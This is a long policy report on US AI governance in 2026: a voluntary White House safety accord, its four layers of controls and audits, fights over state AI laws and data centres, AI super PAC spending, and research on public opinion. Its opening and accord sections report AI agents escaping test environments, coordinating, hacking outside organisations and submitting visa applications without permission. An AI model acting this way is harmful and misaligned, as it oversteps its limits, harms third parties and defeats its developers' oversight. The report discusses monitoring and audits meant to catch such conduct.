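OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It later explained how the agents had coordinated with one another. This incident did more than any other to bring safety back to the White House's attention. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

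Other companies reported incidents like OpenAI's. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a similar incident. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) also lists Google among the companies that admitted their programs had hacked others.

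Most earlier safety commitments had focused on the public release of models, but the models in these incidents did their damage while developers were still testing them. A 30-day government review before release might therefore come too late.

On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI was already facing a class action over the incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that it is liable even though its agents acted autonomously.

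By then several developers had called for a slower pace, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and more than half of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that month that a slowdown would be good. On September 21 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not join them.

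### Who wrote the accord

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the first draft of the accord. He got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in the week before the signing. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated the draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

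One of the companies that the 2026 accord would bind wrote the draft, which took about a week. The White House started the 2023 talks, which lasted for weeks.

The companies had good reasons to want an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Outside audits might reassure investors as well as voters. A voluntary promise would also be less burdensome than the mandatory testing that other countries were demanding, especially if the companies could choose its wording.

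Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology". The timing supports that description. So does Trump's effort that day to win people over to data centres, for which he said the executives had promised more local benefits. But the accord's text reflects those fears less than the event does. It contains nothing about jobs, the most common worry in polls, and it isn't the regulation that most voters want. Its most specific clause is about models that hack, which had embarrassed the companies all summer. The administration seems to have been trying to calm the public without giving it the policy it asked for.

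### The four layers of control

More than 30 people attended the lunch, but only six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump signed too. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

The document has two names. Its heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms almost in full. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models must put in place four "layers of controls and audits":

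- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal checking team.** These employees make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
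- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, in which an outside auditor reports to a committee of the board. Financial auditors, however, follow detailed public standards. The accord names no standards for AI audits, and the AI companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop some.

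Suppose an agent under test finds a way onto the internet and logs into a hospital's computers. The monitoring should catch it, and the company should cut it off. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should discover the weakness, or the auditor should do so at the next assessment. The directors then hear about the weakness and make sure somebody fixes it. But the accord doesn't require the company to tell the hospital, the government or the public. Nor does the company have to delay the model's release, unless its directors decide that a proper fix requires a delay.

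The word "unintended" also limits the hacking clause. A company that deliberately lets a customer use its model to break into computers would not obviously violate the clause.

### No penalties, and a blocked bill

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had broken it. Trump expected commercial pressure to make companies comply. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That pressure is real for a company about to sell shares, but it depends on outsiders finding out that something has gone wrong.

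He also argued that frontier models were too complex for an outsider to "get into". If so, the objection applies to the accord's own auditors as much as to government inspectors.

When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC, although the deception argument that lawyers made about the 2023 commitments should apply to this public promise too. That argument would be hard to use against wording as broad as "robust internal controls", and easier to use against a company that never hired an auditor.

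The accord's last paragraph says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. Trump still opposes a federal law, and Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress was "elusive".

Such a law was still far off. In the Senate that day, a bill to make safety reviews mandatory failed because one senator objected to passing it by a quick procedure that requires every member's consent. The failure is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Its supporters could still seek an ordinary vote, but they would face the usual 60-vote hurdle and a president who opposes such laws.

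### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Sixteen companies by July 2024 | Six companies, five of which had signed in 2023 |
| Models covered | For five of the eight promises, only new models above a set level of power | "Frontier models", undefined, during training and deployment |
| Duties | Red-teaming, information sharing, security of weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks, public reports, research, socially useful AI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside assessment, board oversight |
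| Outside checking | Independent experts take part in red-teaming; nobody checks whether companies keep the promises | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Publication | A public report on each significant new release within scope | No duty to publish anything |
| Enforcement | No penalties of its own | No penalties of its own |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date |

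The accord's main advance over the 2023 promises is the auditor. Researchers who checked those promises had to rely on what companies published, but an auditor with access to a company's systems could see safeguards the company keeps secret, or discover that there are none. The accord also makes directors responsible for safety, which the 2023 text did not.

The accord also covers training, which matters because a company could have kept every 2023 promise about new releases while an unreleased model attacked a stranger's computers. The accord requires the company to monitor that model and prevent the attack. Its wording is also firmer. Companies must "ensure" that their models do not hack in unintended ways, whereas in 2023 they promised only to give cyber risks "significant attention" in testing.

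The 2023 commitments were stronger on openness because they included public reporting. The accord is meant to give the public "confidence", but the auditor reports its findings to the board, and the company can keep even bad findings secret. Most Americans distrust AI companies' leaders, yet they would have to take those leaders' word for the results.

The older text also covered much that the accord leaves out, including bias, watermarks, rewards for people who report flaws, and the theft of model weights. More companies signed the older text. Microsoft's absence from the 2026 accord is a particular weakness, because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

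Neither the accord nor the older promises make a model's release depend on its test results. The accord doesn't replace those promises, so a company that signed both could be held to both.

### Supporters and critics

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

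The accord's strongest point is its speed. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and Congress may never require them. Six leading developers also took on the same duties together, so paying for audits does not put any of them at a disadvantage against the other five.

Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed the accord, called it a start, and Amodei said the companies were still discussing how to address the technology's "very real risks". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the companies had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". His description matches Trump's remark that they would police one another, but the text assigns the checking to an outside auditor. However, each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord has no conflict-of-interest rules like those in Illinois's law.

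Éric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that broke its commitments. He thought an audit would not stop incidents like those of the summer. An audit could help if it found weak controls before an agent got through them, but not if the company knew about the weakness and launched anyway. Barbry still thought companies could not simply ignore such codes while demands for regulation were growing.

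Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the developers' race could reduce the harm to Americans. The accord does little about the race, because it has no terms calling for a slowdown and rivals that didn't sign, including every Chinese developer, can ignore it. This is partly what its supporters wanted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

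The accord may also have changed less than its signing suggested. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. Judging how much is new requires knowing which companies already had outside evaluators and what those evaluators were allowed to see.

### The task force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). This gave the FTC a role again, though in a body the White House controls.

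The task force's first action went further than the accord by telling companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. It was responding to another incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The instruction covered reporting to the government, which the accord had left out, but a task force can't fine a company that fails to report. To enforce its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it would need to rely on some other law.

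At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

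In early December the six companies agreed with the task force on dates for carrying out the accord, which had set none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
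| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The accord's dates make its promises easier to check than any of the 2023 commitments. By January, outsiders should be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is. If all six companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

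The dates are still voluntary, and none of them sets a deadline for finishing an audit. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so at first an auditor may have little to measure a company against. The companies will write those standards themselves. A company could therefore meet every deadline with low standards and an audit that has barely begun.

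## Fights over state AI laws and data centres

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. Sixteen months later, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Much of the technology industry wanted the opposite result both times. Voters' influence on the Senate vote is much less clear than their role in the ballot measures.

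### The ten-year ban

House Republicans put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill of 2025. States would have had to stop enforcing most of their AI laws, and Congress had no federal safety law to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea in the Senate, which rejected it almost unanimously, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

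Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for the ban. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups and musicians' organisations. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and the Democrats were opposed, so four Republicans voting against the ban could defeat it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect laws on children's online safety and her state's law against copying musicians' voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that exempted such laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would nullify the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the whole ban. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz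 voted to remove it. Far fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests.

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but they may have wanted it from Congress rather than the states. AI also ranked low among voters' priorities that year, so probably few senators feared losing their seats over this vote.

The failed deal explains the timing of the vote and its lopsided result. Opposition from governors and child-safety groups better explains why the deal failed, because it gave Republicans respectable reasons to oppose the White House. Governors stood to lose power, and parents' groups could name the laws they would lose. Public worry may have had an indirect effect, since these groups voiced fears that many voters share.

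### Executive action against state laws

Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the provision out of the annual defence bill. A draft executive order leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed an order on December 11.

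The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives several officials a part in the campaign:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states part of their federal broadband money.
- Two federal regulators, for communications and consumer protection, must consider whether federal rules already override some state laws or could do so.
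- The president's advisers must draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state ones.

None of these steps repeals a state law. A lawsuit succeeds only if a judge agrees, and a federal statute has to pass Congress. New York and Illinois completed their laws on frontier models in 2026, after the order. In July the administration was still attacking Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

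Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violates free speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support the next month (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The decision keeps the ban in force but does not settle whether states may pass one, and xAI appealed.

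Technology companies backed the December order, and many civil rights and consumer groups denounced it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who pointed out that a Republican-led Congress had already rejected the policy twice. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised at the signing that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

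The order also tells the president's advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or data centres, apart from general permitting reforms. Child-safety groups had helped defeat the Senate ban, and data centres were about to become the most contentious AI issue in state politics. The White House seems to have avoided the subjects where it expected the most resistance.

### The bills of 2026

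In June 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

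The draft would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data and part of the state's watermarking law. According to a document from one sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while still letting state attorneys general enforce the federal version. The federal fines would be far higher than those of the states, which can seek $1 million for a first violation, no matter how many days it lasts.

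Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a federal maximum. His group advertised in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in exchange for the states' powers.

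In October Politico published Anthropic's own proposal, a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had backed a state AI law, California's SB 53, a year earlier. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

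By September, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but had no quick way to pass a law. The hurdles that had kept Congress from regulating AI were now also keeping it from overriding state AI laws.

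### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption have a serious argument. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. A large company can pay lawyers to follow them all, but a ten-person start-up may not be able to. Another complaint in the December order is that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Three states have in effect written safety rules for developers who serve the whole country, and most Americans cannot vote for those states' legislators. Federal agencies also know more about weapons and foreign hackers than state offices do.

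Trump added that China would "easily catch us" if companies had to obey 50 sets of rules. This argument is more convincing for the many state measures on subjects such as hiring and chatbots than for the frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and apply their main duties only to companies with large revenues.

These are much better reasons to pass a federal law than to suspend state laws before one exists, as the 2025 ban would have done. The House draft was a fairer offer because it included federal duties. The remaining disagreement was over whether states could go further than those duties. Preventing them from doing so gives companies certainty, but it leaves the public dependent on Congress to update the rules when the technology changes.

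State legislators have tried to avoid a patchwork of AI laws by talking to one another. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat with nine members from seven states, founded by Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Members share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said he and his co-sponsor dropped a weakened section on audits from their bill partly because other members feared it would become the most any state could require. The chat had no Republican members, so any common standard it produced would come only from Democrats.

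### Why data centres provoke stronger resistance

In October 2026 researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) asked 2,980 Americans about regulating AI and data centres. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, give the results:

| Group | Government does too little to regulate AI | Government does too little to regulate data centres |
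|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76% | 78% |
| Democrats | 86% | 88% |
| Independents and others | 72% | 73% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% |
| Daily AI users | 73% | 73% |

The two columns are almost identical, so demand for regulation can't explain why local officials have lost office over data centres while frontier safety has rarely damaged anyone's career. Mostly the same people presumably want both kinds of regulation, but they can more easily see the harm from data centres and do something about it.

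A data centre is a large building full of computers, which need electricity and often water for cooling. Residents worry about data centres' demand for water and power, the noise from cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land they use, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Voters also cited electricity costs and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

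Data centres can raise household electricity bills. In a hypothetical case, a utility with 100,000 customers spends $120 million on lines and substations for a new data centre and recovers the money equally from all of them over ten years. Each customer pays $10 a month before interest, and knows what the charge is for and where the data centre is. People who fear that AI will escape human control can't point to a similar charge, and no local authority could remove that danger.

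Residents can also take their complaints to local government. A town council can refuse to rezone land, and in many places citizens can force a vote. Some residents were already organised. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over utility costs and pollution for years before the November votes.

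Data centres also bring construction jobs, investment and property taxes. A town that refuses one gives these up, but its residents can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere. If every town tries to keep data centres out for this reason, developers will build where residents are least organised, which may not be where data centres do the least harm.

### Refusals at the ballot box

The 41 ballot measures of November 3 were in ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities approved outright bans. Data centres lost every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

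Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, went furthest. Residents voted for a ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's planned $1 billion data centre there. The data centre could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, about as much as a million American homes use on average. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

Ballot questions like these tend to come up where people are already angry, so a score of 40 to 1 does not measure national opinion. Some of the Illinois measures were also only advisory. But wider polls found opposition too. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and in NBC News' national exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

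The same exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is far higher than the 21% who put AI in their top five issues in Navigator's poll a month earlier, but that poll made people choose among issues. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show whether voters were worried about losing their jobs or annoyed about their electricity bills.

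The best sign that politicians felt the pressure came from Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, blamed the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, for the speed of data centre construction and called for a moratorium until the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. On September 21, six weeks before the election, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres, but he still lost. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat for the Democrats, had called for an end to the state's tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

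Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia after campaigning against the expansion, and they won control of Congress. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his defeated opponent "the face of data centers". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win these races. The anger probably did help in some places, but the party totals don't show how much, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and Democrats also won where data centres were a minor issue. The Piqua recall is better evidence, because the issue there was the officials' support for one project.

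The parties offered voters a choice on data centres. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports *Newsweek*'s ratings of members of Congress, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On AI policy as a whole, the ratings were mixed across party lines, so a voter who wanted stricter safety rules would have found it harder to know which party to support.

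### The promises on power costs

The White House tried to remove the most common complaint about data centres. In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power supply and grid improvements their data centres need so that households don't have to.

In the example of the utility, a company that kept this promise would pay the $120 million and the $10 monthly charge would disappear, but residents would still face the noise, the water use and the loss of land. They would also have to trust the company to pay. In USC's survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% had no trust at all in the national government. Many voters distrusted both parties to the pledge, so they had reason to prefer a ban they could enforce.

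### The money behind AI candidates

Companies that expect to lose a public argument can still try to influence who writes the laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

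The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

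Their main contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, so the race accounted for more than a quarter of all AI political spending. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated a prominent opponent without getting a friendlier candidate on that issue, and the result is weak evidence of whether the district's voters wanted AI rules.

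In the general election both networks backed losers:

| Contest | Candidate supported | Who paid | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First's Republican arm | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
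| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Public First's Republican arm | $857,426 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future's Democratic arm | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm | $590,428 | Conceded, 45.7% to 51.5% |

In South Carolina, AI committees' spending became a campaign issue. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won the general-election race on which the committees had spent the most (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In Florida, by contrast, the candidate backed by the network that wants more AI regulation lost to the one backed by the network that wants less. Party seems to have mattered more than either network's views on AI, since most of the Republicans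 the two networks supported in close races lost.

The committees had become cautious well before November. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres. In October Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

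*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives another possible reason to avoid close races: committees can buy goodwill and a flattering success rate by giving modest support to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Still, the AI networks had spent most of their primary money on competitive races, so the later retreat looks more like a response to public hostility than a fixed strategy.

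Crypto and AI committees together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the time of White's first count, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Most of the committees' money came from crypto, so the figure is only a rough guide to the AI committees' record.

A political committee can influence policy even when it loses elections. It can fund attacks on a legislator over any subject, and colleagues who see them may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in Bores's chat, told Axios that the one or two people who lead on such a bill often face "the biggest entities in the world". The November results weaken the threat of such spending, particularly where a candidate can use the money as a line of attack. The threat remains in primaries, where turnout is lower and a few million dollars can have more effect.

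### What decided each dispute

| | State AI laws | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Low for most voters in 2025 | High where companies plan to build |
| Visible cost | A future harm that a missing law might have prevented | Bills, water, noise and land in a known place |
| Organised opposition | Governors, attorneys general, unions, child-safety and AI safety groups | Residents, environmental groups and candidates for office |
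| Who decides | Congress and the courts | Councils, governors and often voters themselves |
| If nobody acts | State laws stay in force | A project with its permits goes ahead |

Opponents of preemption had the easier task because they only had to stop legislation from passing. A few Republican senators, supported by well-placed groups, were enough to block it in 2025, and later proposals faced a Congress that rarely passes anything on AI. The outcome matched the public's preference for regulation, but it would probably have been the same if most voters had never heard of the proposed ban.

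Opponents of data centres won votes because people could see the burden on their communities, which gave them a reason to vote on an opinion that was already widespread. Local ballots also let opponents act without persuading a legislature. But these victories gave them control only over land and electricity. Piqua's ban can keep Meta's computers out of the city, but it doesn't require Meta to test the models it trains elsewhere.

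## Whether public opinion changes AI law

Voters in Piqua banned data centres directly. Legislatures, governors and agencies write nearly all other AI rules, so the public can influence those only indirectly. Political scientists have spent decades measuring that influence on subjects such as taxes and defence, but there is much less evidence on AI.

### When opinion and policy move together

Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy. The two usually moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They judged that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive to the public on every issue.

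Public opinion on AI met only some of these conditions. Concern rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed high, so the change was large and lasting. But few voters treated AI as a priority until the second half of 2026. If the older pattern holds, AI policy should follow opinion more closely from now on than it did in 2023.

### Average voters, the affluent and organised groups

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They recorded whether the government made each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking Americans about it between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on either side.

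Gilens and Page found that support among average citizens predicted policy when considered alone, but had almost no effect when they put all three influences into one model. A change that one in five affluent people supported had an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for a change that four in five supported. The chance stayed at around 30% however many average citizens were in favour. In a reply to critics posted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page wrote that less well-off Americans "have essentially no influence over what their government does".

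They also found that when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only 43% of the time. At that rate, even a very popular AI bill would be more likely to fail than to pass.

Critics have challenged the finding about average citizens in several ways. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalysed the same data. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, it found that most affluent and most middle-income people took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the middle got its way on 87 of these, nearly half (47%). The poor did worse, with proposals that only they favoured succeeding 18.6% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies.

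Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more technical criticism of Gilens's earlier work. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens kept only the proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this choice can hide the influence of the poor through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each of two groups disappears when a researcher combines them.

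An invented example with four kinds of proposal shows how this happens:

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 40% |
| The rich | 40% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

An extra 20 points of support among the poor raises a proposal's chance of adoption by 10 points, whichever group likes the proposal more. But a single straight line fitted to all four rows is flat, so a researcher who saw only that line would conclude that support among the poor has no effect. The line is flat because the proposals that the poor like most start from a lower chance of adoption, which cancels out the effect of their support.

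Enns does not claim to have shown that politicians listen to middle-income people. The correlation between middle-income and affluent people's support in these data is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, so no one can reliably determine which group politicians followed. He also thinks the joint model in the 2014 article depends too much on an uncertain correction for measurement error. When he treated the public as a single group, its support predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups. The estimates were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, but the gap between the first two could be due to chance.

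The statistician Andrew Gelman was only partly persuaded. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), he points out that proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns replies that this does not always give the affluent an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. By Gelman's measure the affluent liked the cut more, although about five in six of them opposed it.

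Both accept that the data provide no evidence about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. This matters for AI because a few investors and executives have given tens of millions of dollars to influence elections, and a study of the top tenth of earners can't detect the effect of that money.

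### The public as a thermostat

Opinion can also respond to policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared voters to a thermostat that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. His model is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. A negative R means that people want less.

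Suppose a scale of AI rules runs from 0, for no rules at all, to 10, for a government licence for every model:

| What has happened | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weak rules exist | 6 | 2 | 4 |
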